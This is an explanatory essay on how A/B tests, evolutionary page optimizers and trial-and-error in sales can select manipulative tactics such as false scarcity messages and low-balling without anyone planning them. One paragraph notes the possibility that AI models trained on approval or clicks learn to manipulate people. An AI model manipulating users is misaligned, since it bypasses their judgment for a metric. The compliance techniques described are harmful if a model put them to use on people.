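# How markets and A/B tests select manipulative tactics that no one planned

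## What it means for a tactic to manipulate without a planner

A tactic is a repeatable way of influencing people, such as a headline formula, a sales script, advertising copy or a website button. Many tactics stay in use because they brought in clicks or money, and the people who use them often cannot explain why they work. Some work by bypassing people's judgment, and such a tactic can become established even if nobody set out to create one.

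A hypothetical online shop loses many customers just before they pay, so its team writes five messages to test beside the "Buy" button. One promises free returns, one names the delivery day, one quotes a happy customer, one thanks the visitor, and one reads "Only 2 left". The last is false, because the warehouse holds several hundred of the item. A team member remembered the line from another site and added it to bring the total to five, and nobody checked the stock. For two weeks the shop shows each message to a fifth of its visitors. "Only 2 left" sells the most, so the team shows it to everyone. Nobody asks why it won. It probably won because some visitors believed it and hurried to buy before comparing prices or thinking about whether they wanted the item.

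This section deliberately uses a loose definition of manipulation, as influence that works by getting round or distorting a person's judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most philosophical accounts into three rough families, which describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. The shop's message partly fits the last two, since it plants a false belief about the stock and makes delay feel risky. Many accounts also require the influencer to intend such an effect, and on those accounts the message might not count as manipulation.

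Under this definition, whether a message is manipulative depends on how it influences people. Sales figures alone don't show this, so a team that keeps whatever sells best will keep both honest and manipulative messages. If the shop really had two items left, the same three words would give the customer a good reason to decide soon. The promise of free returns might have won the test because it addressed a worry that customers actually had. Appeals to feeling aren't always manipulative either. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which may tell a smoker nothing new without obviously distorting his judgment.

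### Selection, tests and functions

Selection occurs when a thing exists in several versions, some versions succeed more than others, and people, or some other process, keep or copy the successful ones more than the rest because of the effects that made them successful. The shop has five messages with unequal sales, and its team keeps the best seller.

Selection does not require genes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains, Darwin's theory requires offspring to resemble their parents but is largely neutral about what causes the resemblance, which could be learning. Darwin himself applied the theory to language. He held that shorter and easier words prevail over their rivals, and he insisted that this was literally natural selection. When the competing items are things that people learn or copy, the process is called cultural selection.

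The same entry cites the American philosopher and psychologist William James, who argued in 1880 that the key to Darwin's mechanism is that it separates the causes of variation from the causes of selection. The shop's message likewise arose for one reason and survived for another, since someone wrote it to fill a fifth slot and it stayed because it brought in sales. No one planned to mislead customers at either step, but every customer saw a misleading message. Such a tactic is *designerless*, meaning that no one planned its manipulative effect, even though people wrote the words and chose the measure of success.

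The shop's trial was an A/B test, an experiment that shows competing versions of a page or message, called variants, to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their responses on a metric such as clicks, sales or return visits. Because chance decides who sees which variant, the experimenters can attribute a large enough difference in the metric to the variant itself. They learn that it raised sales, but not how. Some of the vocabulary of testing already resembles that of biology. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), the opening chapter of a handbook on such experiments, lists "fitness function" among the synonyms for the measure that decides the outcome.

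In the philosophy of biology, an item's *etiological function* is an effect that explains, through past selection, why the item exists or persists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its etiological function, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a version of this idea, the proper function, that covers customs, words and artifacts as well as organs. If "Only 2 left" remains on the page because it hurries people, then hurrying people is at least a candidate for its function, whatever anyone at the shop intended.

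### Three grades of "no designer"

"Nobody planned it" can describe different situations. The shop's message could belong to any of three grades, depending on what the team knew and who or what chose it.

A team can foresee a manipulative effect without aiming at it. Suppose someone on the team remarks that a message will make customers falsely believe the stock is running out, and the others regret this but keep the message to meet their sales target. Saying this tactic had "no designer" is a stretch, because the message increases sales by creating the false belief. A team that knows this and keeps the message for the sake of the sales is using the belief as a means, and it is hard to see what more a planner would have done. "No designer" fits better when the manipulative effect doesn't contribute to the goal. For example, a shop might shorten its checkout to save regular customers time,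 knowing that a few others will now buy before they have thought it over.

In the **unforeseen** case, which is the story as first told, nobody expected the effect or understood it afterwards. Even experienced teams seem to know little in advance about how their variants will perform. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a 2012 proposal at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to lengthen the headlines of advertisements by moving up the text from the line below. It sat in a queue for more than six months, until a developer tried it because the code was easy to write. Within hours an automatic alarm went off because revenue was too high, which usually means a bug. But the increase was real. Revenue had risen by 12 percent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the measures of user experience had not significantly worsened. According to the same chapter, only a third of the ideas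 tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, and in heavily optimized products such as Bing and Google the rate for some measures was about 10 to 20 percent.

Nothing suggests that the longer headlines manipulated anyone, and the Bing team failed to foresee the size of a success. A copywriter may not know whether a false claim will sell and still know that it is false. Poor forecasting makes it more believable that people didn't know how a tactic worked, but it does not prove this in any given case. They can also find out later. If customers complain that an item was never scarce and the team leaves the message up, the tactic moves into the foreseen grade, even though the message hasn't changed. People in the same firm can also differ in what they know. A copywriter may know exactly how a line works while a manager has only looked at the sales table.

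**Automated.** Here no person picked the variant, because software did. Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues (2017), in *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation*, describe a commercial product of this kind called Ascend, which searches for web pages that get more visitors to "convert", that is, to buy, register or take some other desired action. A designer first lists the parts of the page that may change, such as the button color or the call to action, and a few permitted values for each. Then the program takes over:

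1. It generates a starting set of pages, each differing from the existing page in one element.
2. It shows every page to a limited number of real visitors, for instance 2,000, and records how many convert.
3. It discards the worse half and breeds new pages from the better half, by recombining the elements of two successful pages and now and then changing one element at random.
4. It repeats the test with the new set, and at the end delivers the best design found.

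The main trial used a site that steers visitors to online education programs. Nine changeable elements allowed 381,024 possible pages. Over 60 days the program tested 111 of them in 599,008 visitor interactions, and its best design converted 8.22 percent of visitors, compared with 5.61 percent for the human-designed page. A separate A/B test measured a 43.5 percent improvement. The winning pages had bright backgrounds that drew the eye to the search box, and buttons reading "Get Started" or "Find my Program" instead of "Request Info". *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) shows a brash sign-up box evolved by the same product, Ascend, and says that people were unlikely to have designed it. Ascend produced such boxes so often that the designers nicknamed it "the ugly widget generator", but this one did 45 percent better than the original. *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate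 Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2018) describes a later refinement in which the software also allocates visitors among the candidate pages, sending traffic where further measurement is most useful.

The trial shows that a page can win even though no one designed it as a whole or preferred it to its rivals. People still wrote every permitted value, chose conversions as the metric and decided whether to adopt the result. A bright background is hardly manipulation, and it may simply have helped visitors find the button. But if someone had put "Only 2 left" on the list of values, nothing in the procedure as Miikkulainen and colleagues describe it would have treated a false line differently from a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation discusses a similar algorithm, which tries out variations of a platform's interface and keeps those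 that increase some targeted behavior. According to the entry, the algorithm would plausibly settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately.

### How breeders select without planning

People can deliberately keep one message and drop four others without planning the outcome. Darwin described the same thing among animal breeders in *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*. He called it methodical selection when a breeder works "with a distinct object in view", such as a new strain better than any in the country. He thought another form, which he called unconscious selection, was more important for his argument. A man who keeps pointers, a breed of hunting dog, tries to get good dogs and breeds from the best of them, but he has "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed". Darwin inferred that this habit, continued over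 centuries, would alter the breed anyway.

Darwin's second illustration, taken from the writer William Youatt, is of two flocks of Leicester sheep. Their owners, Mr. Buckley and Mr. Burgess, had both bred purely from the stock of one earlier breeder, Mr. Bakewell, for more than fifty years. The flocks still became distinct strains, which neither man could have expected or even wished for. Each had presumably chosen his breeding animals with care, year after year, and the divergence was the combined result of those choices. Darwin kept the distinction in his later book on domesticated animals and plants, where the heading of the chapter *Selection by Man* places methodical, unconscious and natural selection side by side.

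A team that sets out to build a page that rushes its customers is selecting methodically. A team that merely keeps whichever page sells best is more like the owner of the pointers, but it knows less than he does about what it is selecting. He can see what he likes in a dog, such as its nose or its steadiness in the field, and misses only the long-run change in the breed. The team sees only a sales figure, so it may also not know which quality it is selecting for.

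A single test of five messages can only promote one that a person has already written, just as one season's breeding can only favor dogs that already exist. Producing a page or sales script that no one would have thought of takes many rounds, each adding new variations to what survived the last. Ascend goes through these rounds in weeks. In ordinary commerce, the process may take years and involve many firms, as people borrow each other's lines, alter them a little and drop the ones that fail.

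### Three questions

A manipulative formula can become common without selection, so whether selection spread it is a question of fact. Someone may have understood the formula from the start and taught it to others. Or people may change what they copy in the same ways, so that similar versions keep appearing even if successful ones aren't copied more often.

If selection is the right explanation, does a history of selection give a tactic a function, and could that function replace the intention that many accounts of manipulation require? If the answer to both is yes, "Only 2 left" is there to hurry people in much the same sense that a heart is there to pump blood, and the message could be manipulative even if the shop doesn't know this.

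The remaining question is whether training an AI model is the same kind of process. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system may learn to manipulate even if its designers didn't intend it, either because it imitates human writing that contains manipulation or because its training rewards approval, clicks or viewing time, which manipulation can raise. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating the people who give it. Both present this as a possibility and make no claim about how common it is. Such training resembles the shop's test in that a measured human response determines what is kept. But much of it uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one model's parameters in the direction that most reduces a measured error.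 The shop had five rival messages and discarded four, and it is not obvious what would correspond to those messages in the training of a single model.

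## Sales scripts and compliance techniques refined by trial and error

Long before websites, sellers compared sales pitches by hand, and each round could take weeks or a whole selling season. Some kept good records of what they varied, what they counted and how they taught the winning version to others. It is much harder to find out whether they understood why one pitch worked better than another.

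### A sales talk learned by heart

John H. Patterson ran the National Cash Register Company (NCR) from 1884 until his death in 1922. Its salesmen had to persuade shopkeepers to buy a machine that most had always managed without. According to The Objective Standard's *How John H. Patterson Modernized Industry*, many businesspeople at the time believed that good salesmen were born that way. Patterson disagreed and asked his best salesman, Joseph Crane, for his method. Crane said he had worked out a logical presentation of the register's benefits, which he gave to every prospect. Patterson had a stenographer take the talk down, and the typed version became the company's first sales manual.

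The trade magazine Selling Power puts the length of the script at 400 words and describes its four steps: approach, proposition, demonstration and close. During the approach, the salesman said he wanted to help the owner improve the business and did not mention the cash register. This presumably made it harder for the owner to refuse the machine before hearing about it.

The variants were the sales talks that different salesmen had developed, and the measure was how much each man sold. Crane's version spread because Patterson ordered everyone to memorize it. When many of the older salesmen balked, he introduced tests and fired the men who failed or refused to learn the text. This made the copying very accurate, but it gave salesmen little room to try the new variants that further selection would have required.

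Crane composed his talk deliberately and could explain its logic, but nobody isolated its effect. Selling Power reports that sales soared among the men who learned it, but they were also the men willing to follow Patterson's orders. Patterson was making other changes too. *John H. Patterson and the Sales Strategy of the National Cash Register* (Friedman, 1998) lists assigned territories, conventions, sales contests and pressure on salesmen to rid their regions of competitors. *John H. Patterson and the early sales practices of NCR* (Hawes, 2021) adds high commissions and "unsavory sales practices" that led to a criminal conviction, which an appeals court later overturned. NCR came to dominate its industry, but that success doesn't show how much Crane's 400 words contributed.

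### Counting coupons

Mail-order advertisers printed a different code, or key, on the reply coupon of each advertisement so they could tell which advertisement had produced each reply. The American copywriter Claude Hopkins described the practice in *Scientific Advertising* (1923). Advertisers varied headlines, pictures, sizes and arguments, and worked out what each reply and each dollar of sales had cost them. Hopkins reported that changing only the headline could multiply an advertisement's returns five or ten times. He wrote, "When one method invariably proves best, that method becomes a fixed principle."

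He also saw that a count of replies could mislead, because an advertisement may attract many people who never buy anything. He therefore based his final judgment on the cost per customer or per dollar of sales.

Advertising agencies kept their winning advertisements on file. Hopkins noted that people came and went but left their records for those who followed. He also advised his readers to study any mail-order advertisement that kept appearing, because its owner would not go on paying for it unless it brought in money. A competitor could therefore copy a successful headline without seeing its results or knowing why it worked. Another old manual, *How To Write Advertisements That Sell*, has one chapter on testing to find the best copy and another on keeping specimen advertisements for reference.

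John Caples, who published *Tested Advertising Methods* in 1932, belonged to the same tradition. His headline for a mail-order music course, "They Laughed When I Sat Down at the Piano", was imitated by other copywriters for decades. Caples wrote that he had seen one advertisement sell nineteen and a half times as much as another that filled the same space in the same publication. He credited the difference to the appeal, the reason the advertisement gave for buying, and his book taught readers which kinds of appeal and headline had performed best. Later editions describe the split run, which, much like an A/B test, places different advertisements in alternate copies of a single newspaper issue. This removes the differences between days and readerships that could spoil a comparison.

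Both men tried to explain their winners as well as count them. In a chapter on psychology, Hopkins observed that an offer limited to a certain class of people, such as war veterans or members of a lodge, drew a better response than a general offer. He thought people who qualify for an advantage will go to some trouble to avoid losing it. If the restriction's only purpose is to produce this reaction, it resembles "Only 2 left". Advertisers may have first noticed the effect in their returns, but anyone who limited an offer after reading Hopkins knew what the limit was for.

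### From the showroom to the laboratory

Psychologists who study compliance, meaning agreement to a request, got much of their material from sellers. Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, recounts that the social psychologist Robert Cialdini spent a few years undercover in car dealerships and other sales jobs to learn which techniques worked best. Sellers had names for some of these techniques before psychologists tested them. In 1965, an article on the "foot-in-the-door" technique in the trade magazine *American Salesman* advised sellers to start a customer with a small order. The first well-known experiment on the technique appeared a year later.

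Low-balling comes from car sales. The seller gets the customer to agree to an attractive price and then raises it. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) describes a salesperson who, shortly after the customer has agreed, claims to discover that the owner would lose money on the deal and that the car really costs $500 more. Cialdini saw the tactic while posing as a trainee at a Chevrolet dealership, and wrote that the dealer never meant to honor the first price.

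Cialdini and colleagues tested a version of the low-ball technique in 1978 by telephoning students to ask whether they would take part in a psychology study. Some students were told at once that it began at seven in the morning, while others were told only after they had agreed. Of the students who learned the hour late, 18 out of 34 turned up, compared with 7 out of 29 who had known it from the start. When Burger and Caputo combined 19 published comparisons, they found that 53.7 percent of people complied after a low-ball and 32.6 percent complied when they heard the full terms immediately. A larger analysis covering 4,733 people, *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (2016), found that low-balling multiplied the odds of agreement by about two and a half.

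The effect depends on details that a seller could easily get wrong. In one of the studies that Burger and Caputo review, 26.3 percent of people gave $2 to a cancer charity when asked for that amount directly. Among people who had first agreed to give $1.50, 40.5 percent went up to $2, compared with 10.8 percent of those who had first agreed to 50 cents. In two other experiments, the effect shrank or vanished when someone new announced the higher cost. A car salesman who blames the owner but delivers the bad news himself avoids this problem, whether or not he knows about it.

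Nobody is sure why low-balling works. People may feel committed to the action, or to the person they said yes to, or they may worry about looking insincere if they back out. Burger and Caputo find some support for each explanation and cannot choose between them.

The evidence for foot-in-the-door is weaker. This technique starts with a small request that most people grant and follows it with a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on it in 1966. According to Macmillan Learning, the first involved 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California, and the second involved 112 people, nearly all of them women. In the first experiment, the researchers telephoned to ask whether they could send five or six men into the house for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. About 22 percent of the women with no earlier contact agreed, compared with about 53 percent of those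 who had answered a few questions about household soaps several days before.

In the other, more famous experiment, residents saw a picture of a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" and were asked whether they would have it in their front yard. According to the textbook publisher W. W. Norton, 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had previously been asked to display a small sign about safe driving. The second group included anyone who had refused the small sign. The usual explanation is that people who agree to something small begin to see themselves as the kind of person who helps with such causes.

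*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that later researchers have never obtained an effect of that size. It also describes a direct replication of the original study in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. The requester first asks for something so large that almost everyone refuses, then asks for what he really wants. In 1975 Cialdini and colleagues asked 72 students at Arizona State University to accompany a group of young delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo. About 17 percent agreed when this was the only request, and half agreed when they had just refused to volunteer regularly at a juvenile detention center for two years. A third group heard the two-year commitment described but was not asked to make it,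 and 25 percent of these students agreed to the zoo trip, so the contrast with a bigger favor could not explain the whole effect. Cialdini proposed that people treat the smaller request as a concession and feel that they owe one in return.

The door-in-the-face result has held up better. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, 2021), and Genschow's SPSP article, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, reports almost the same pattern among 410 people at the University of Cologne. The average effect across studies is small, though. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports a correlation of .14 between using the technique and getting a yes, and of .08 between using it and getting people to do what was asked. If about half of all people comply, that means roughly 57 percent agree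 with the technique and 43 percent without it, while 54 percent follow through with it and 46 percent without it. An earlier review announced by the University at Buffalo found a similar gap, with the technique far less successful at getting people to hand over cash than at getting them to agree.

Research on a related technique, adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request, is a reason to be careful with all these averages. An earlier meta-analysis had found that the phrase increases compliance. In *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023) judged only seven of the studies to have a low risk of bias, and together those seven showed no effect.

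### A letter that most people disbelieve

In an advance-fee scam, a stranger promises the recipient a fortune and then asks for money to release it. Many of the letters tell an absurd story about a dead official's millions in West Africa. About half of the examples in one online collection named Nigeria, which was already notorious for this fraud. This looks like a failure of trial and error, because a more believable story should get more replies.

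Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in 2012, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, that more replies could mean less profit. Sending the letters costs almost nothing. The expensive part is the correspondence that follows, and the scammer wastes that effort on anyone who becomes suspicious before paying. Suppose he writes to N people and a fraction d of them would eventually pay. Let t be the share of these victims who reply, and f the share of everyone else who replies. If a victim brings a net gain G and a reply from someone who never pays costs C in wasted work, his expected profit is

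N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C].

A believable letter draws more replies both from people who would pay and from people who wouldn't. When victims are rare, answering the extra fruitless replies can cost more than the extra victims bring in. In an invented example, a scammer writes to 100,000 people, of whom 10 would pay. He gains $2,000 from each victim and spends $20 on each correspondence that comes to nothing. If a believable letter draws replies from 9 victims and 1,000 others, he gains $18,000, spends $20,000 on the others and loses $2,000. If an absurd letter draws 6 victims and 50 others, he gains $12,000, spends $1,000 on the others and makes $11,000. The absurd letter is more profitable because most people who would never pay don't reply, so he spends nothing on them. If answering replies cost nothing, the believable letter would make more money.

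The senders did not need to know any of this. A scammer who tried different stories and kept the most profitable one would end up with the absurd letter, while one who judged stories by the number of replies would discard it. Hopkins's warning about worthless replies applies here too. But Herley's argument shows only that the absurd letter can be profitable, which would be true whether scammers had worked out the reason, stumbled on it or copied a story already in circulation. Showing selection would require evidence that senders dropped believable letters because those letters earned less.

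Even if such evidence turned up, the case would be unusual because the senders plainly intend to defraud people. At most, the letter's absurdity is unplanned, and it determines who stays in the conversation long enough for the scammer to deceive them, but does not itself deceive anyone.

### When trial and error picks the wrong thing

Few sellers had records like Hopkins's coupon files. Suppose a salesman closes a fifth of his calls and tries two equally good opening lines on fifty prospects each. In more than a third of such comparisons, chance alone will put one line at least four sales ahead. Psychologists have also used small samples. Another of the 1978 low-ball experiments compared two groups of ten people, and six complied in the group that was low-balled and two in the other. If the effects are as small as those in the recent door-in-the-face review, a fundraiser would have to approach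 hundreds of people with the technique and hundreds without it before he could rely on the difference.

A salesman can credit the wrong part of his script. He gets one result for the whole script, so a sentence that does nothing, or even loses sales, can survive because the sentences around it work. Changing one headline at a time avoids this problem, but only if everything else stays the same. In direct mail that includes the mailing list, because a good letter can fail if it goes to a poor list of names.

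Habits can form even when they do nothing to produce success. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Most developed routines such as turning in circles, and Skinner thought they were repeating whatever they had happened to be doing when the food arrived. Later researchers disputed that explanation, but a salesman can still mistake coincidence for cause. If he makes three sales on a morning when he opened with a joke, he may go on telling the joke for years and teach it to his trainees.

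A tactic can also do harm that the seller never counts. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique* warns that the method may lose its power over time if people detect it. A salesman on commission knows he made the sale, but he may never find out that the customer felt tricked and bought from someone else the next time.

Selection can still spread better sales lines even when individual sellers misjudge which ones work. If salesmen with effective scripts earn more and stay in the trade, while the others leave or lose their jobs, the effective scripts become more common. Commissions, contests and dismissals can all have this effect. However, the process is slow and noisy, and a line's age or popularity is weak evidence that it works.

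### What the sellers knew

Low-balling is the clearest case of deliberate manipulation here. The dealer quotes a price that he intends to withdraw, and he needs the customer to believe it. He may not know whether the customer later gives in out of commitment or embarrassment, and researchers don't know either. So people can deliberately design a manipulative tactic without understanding why it works.

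Door-in-the-face could more easily have arisen without any intent to manipulate. Cialdini recounts that a Boy Scout once asked him to buy circus tickets at five dollars each and, when he declined, offered him chocolate bars for a dollar. Cialdini bought two, although he doesn't like chocolate. The boy may have planned this, or he may have started with the tickets because they raised more money and kept the chocolate for people who said no. If he had noticed that chocolate sold well after the tickets were refused and told the other scouts, the sequence could have spread without anyone planning to make buyers feel indebted. That history is only a possibility, and fundraisers can now read about the technique in a textbook and use it on purpose.

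Hopkins and Caples document clearly that they kept the ads that did best in coupon returns. To show that no one designed a manipulative tactic, the records would also have to show that the people who kept it had not foreseen its effect on customers' judgment. Sales manuals are poor evidence of this because their writers made a living by explaining success. They could supply a reason for a winning headline after the coupons had come in, whether or not anyone had thought of that reason when choosing it. A seller who left no explanation may not have had one, or may have preferred not to write it down.

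## How an A/B test selects a message

Random assignment lets a website's operators compare messages on similar groups of people, which a salesman can rarely do. Even with millions of visitors, the operators can mistake a message that did well by chance for an effective one.

Upworthy, an American publisher started in 2012, tested its articles before publishing them widely. Researchers later obtained its records, so we can follow the whole procedure. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) collected 32,487 of its tests from January 2013 to April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive* and interviewed seven current and former employees about how the tests worked.

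Writers looked for online material that they thought more people would enjoy with better promotion. They built an article around it and made several "packages", each combining a headline with an image and sometimes a short description. Whenever a browser requested a page, the site's software picked one package at random to display. Editors watched a dashboard that showed how many visitors had received each package and how many had clicked. When they thought they had enough information, they stopped the test and chose one package to show everyone. If none satisfied them, they changed the wording or the images and ran another test.

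Winning styles also carried over to later rounds, and other publishers adopted headlines like those of Upworthy's most widely shared stories.

According to *TEA-Time* (2026), the random assignment failed between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014. A fault in the site's cache delivered one package at a time, so different packages reached visitors at different times. The archive's maintainers estimate that this affected about 22 percent of the tests. Upworthy kept testing throughout, so a package may have won in those months because of when it appeared.

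### What people need to understand

People write the variants, choose what to count, decide when to stop the test and approve the winner. Upworthy's editors used their own judgment at each step and sometimes chose a package that had not scored best. The writers submitted only the packages they expected to influence readers most.

An A/B test can select a winning message without anyone knowing why it won. Kohavi (2016), in slides for a talk on online experiments, illustrates this with the naval surgeon James Lind's trial of scurvy treatments. Lind divided twelve sailors into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered, but Lind did not understand why. He later treated patients with lemon juice that he had concentrated by heating, which destroyed the vitamin C.

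An editor can credit the wrong part of a winning version. At Upworthy, the headline and image often changed together, so an editor might put questions in his next ten headlines when readers had clicked because of a new image. Further tests could correct the mistake, but only if they included enough readers.

### How many people a test needs

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a standard rule for the size of a test with two equal groups. When the response is simply a click or no click, the rule becomes

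n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where n is the number of people who must see each variant, p is the usual click-through rate and d is the smallest difference in that rate that the experimenters want to detect. The rule assumes a 5 percent significance level, meaning that if the variants were equally good, a difference large enough to count as significant would turn up in 5 percent of tests. It also assumes 80 percent power, meaning that if the true difference is d, four tests in five will detect it.

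The number 16 follows from those two choices. A measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in that difference. For four tests in five to reach significance, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than this threshold, or 2.8 in all. The standard error is the square root of 2p(1 − p)/n. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives a multiplier of 15.7, which statisticians round up to 16.

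Realistic values for headlines come from Price (2023), in *Do negative headlines drive news traffic?*, a summary of a study of 22,743 Upworthy tests. The average click-through rate was 1.39 percent, and one negative word in a headline of typical length raised the rate by 2.3 percent. That is a relative gain, so the rate would rise from 1.39 to about 1.42 percent, and d is about 0.00032. The formula then gives

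n = 16 × 0.0139 × 0.9861 / 0.00032² ≈ 2.1 million people per variant,

if d keeps its unrounded value of 0.0003197.

Upworthy's archive contains 538,272,878 assignments of visitors to 150,817 variants, an average of about 3,570 per variant. With groups of that size, a test would reliably detect only gains of about 56 percent or more, enough to lift the click-through rate from 1.39 to nearly 2.2 percent. Typical tests were not much larger. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) reports medians of 14,342 impressions, 201 clicks and four packages per test. Matias and colleagues note that Upworthy did not calculate in advance how many people a test would need.

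About 50 of 3,570 visitors will click on an average headline, and about 51 will click on one that is 2.3 percent better. Chance commonly moves each count by about seven in either direction. An editor who picks the headline with more clicks, and tosses a coin to break ties, will choose the better one only about 55 times in 100.

Even this small advantage matters when it is repeated over thousands of articles. Suppose every test compares a headline that has some slightly effective feature with one that lacks it. Half of the tested headlines have the feature, but about 55 percent of the published ones do. The feature becomes more common even though no editor has noticed it and no single test could have revealed it.

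Researchers can find such a preference by combining tests. About 600 two-headline tests of Upworthy's average size would supply the 2.1 million people per variant. Real headlines would require more tests because they also differ in other ways. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) used the archive to examine whether a numeral in a headline changed its click rate. Ordinary analysis of one article at a time had little power to detect an effect, but pooling information across all the tests revealed many signs of one.

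### The winner's curse

The variant that wins a test usually looks better than it is. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners* that a variant can finish first because it is good, because it was lucky, or both. Choosing the highest score therefore favors lucky variants, and their luck does not carry over to future visitors. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse.

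The winning variant's measured click-through rate tends to be too high even when all the variants are equally effective. If four headlines each have a true click-through rate of 1.39 percent and each is shown to 3,570 people, the leader will on average record a rate of about 1.59 percent, nearly 15 percent too high. Adding more headlines increases the exaggeration, because the highest of ten scores that vary by chance tends to be higher than the highest of four.

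Requiring statistical significance does not remove the problem when the groups are small. In a two-headline test with 3,570 people in each group, a measured gain must reach about 39 percent to count as significant. If the true gain is 2.3 percent, every significant win for the better headline will overstate that gain at least seventeenfold, and more than a third of the significant results will favor the weaker headline.

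Kohavi and colleagues discuss a case from GuessTheTest, a website that publishes A/B test results. Three of the 82 visitors to a company's existing page took the desired action, compared with 12 of the 75 who saw a new design. GuessTheTest reported this as a 337 percent improvement. Kohavi and his two colleagues had been involved in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen a gain close to that size. They calculated that detecting even a 10 percent improvement would have required about 41,600 visitors per page. The website later added a note saying that the test was too small and suggesting that it be repeated.

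Some winners have no real advantage. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 help and 900 make no difference. With 80 percent power, its tests will identify 80 of the good ideas. At the usual significance level, about 2.5 percent of the useless ideas (22 or 23) will also look like improvements, so roughly 22 percent of the winners will be false. If the tests are so small that their power is only 20 percent, they will identify only 20 good ideas but about as many false winners, so more than half of the winners will be false. Kohavi and colleagues give 10 percent as a rough success rate for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, so the example is not especially pessimistic.

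Upworthy's editors also watched the results as they came in and stopped the test when they felt satisfied. Each time they checked, they had another chance to stop while a headline was ahead by luck.

Publishing the headline with the highest score is still sensible if all the headlines cost the same and one of them has to go out. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found that this rule was the best way to avoid losses from choosing an inferior variant. The exaggeration does harm when a company uses the measured gain to decide whether a change is worth its cost, or when people treat the winner as proof that a technique works. *MUSE* (2025) also notes, in its review of earlier work, that a firm will overestimate what its testing program has achieved if it adds up the gains from only its significant experiments.

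### Letting software move the traffic

An ordinary A/B test keeps showing the weaker variants until someone ends the test. A multi-armed bandit algorithm instead shows the better variants to more visitors while the test is running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to decide when to stop trying different ones and settle on the one that has paid best so far.

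One widely used method is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, where doctors want to learn which treatment is better without giving too many patients the worse one. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe a version that suits clicks on banner advertisements:

1. Give each variant two tallies, one for clicks and one for showings without a click, and start both at 1.
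2. When a visitor arrives, draw a random click rate for each variant from the rates that its tallies make plausible. In mathematical terms, the draw comes from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the tallies. A variant with few showings has a wide range of plausible rates, while one with many showings has a narrow range.
3. Show the visitor the variant with the highest draw.
4. If the visitor clicks, add 1 to that variant's click tally. Otherwise, add 1 to its other tally. Leave the other variants' tallies alone.
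5. Repeat the process for the next visitor.

Russo and colleagues give an example with three variants. The first has succeeded in about 600 of 1,000 showings and the second in about 400 of 1,000. The third has had only a handful of showings, so its estimated rate of about 40 percent is very uncertain. Thompson sampling would show the first variant to about 82 percent of the next visitors, the third to about 18 percent and the second to almost nobody. The second and third have similar estimated rates, but only the third still has a reasonable chance of being the best. A program that always showed the current leader would not test the third any further. It could also stay with a poor variant forever because of a few lucky clicks at the start.

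The method still needs many visitors to separate variants that are nearly equal, although a wrong choice between them makes little difference to the results. Researchers are still studying its mathematical basis, and *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) tries to establish exactly what the method optimizes.

As with Ascend's web pages, no person has to pick the winner. Messages that draw clicks receive more showings, and the others fade out.

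The basic bandit algorithm assumes that each variant's click rate stays the same. Upworthy's staff believed that their audience could change from day to day, because a popular article about a celebrity would draw that celebrity's fans to the site. An ordinary A/B test would spread those fans across all the packages. A bandit that happened to favor one package that day would show it to most of them, and their enthusiasm could inflate its click rate.

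### When a platform chooses the audience

Advertisers on Facebook or Google face a more serious version of this problem. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains that the platforms' testing tools randomize which users are eligible to see each ad. The platform's targeting algorithm then chooses which of those users actually see it, based partly on predictions of who will respond to that ad. The two ads can therefore reach different kinds of people during the test, a pattern known as divergent delivery.

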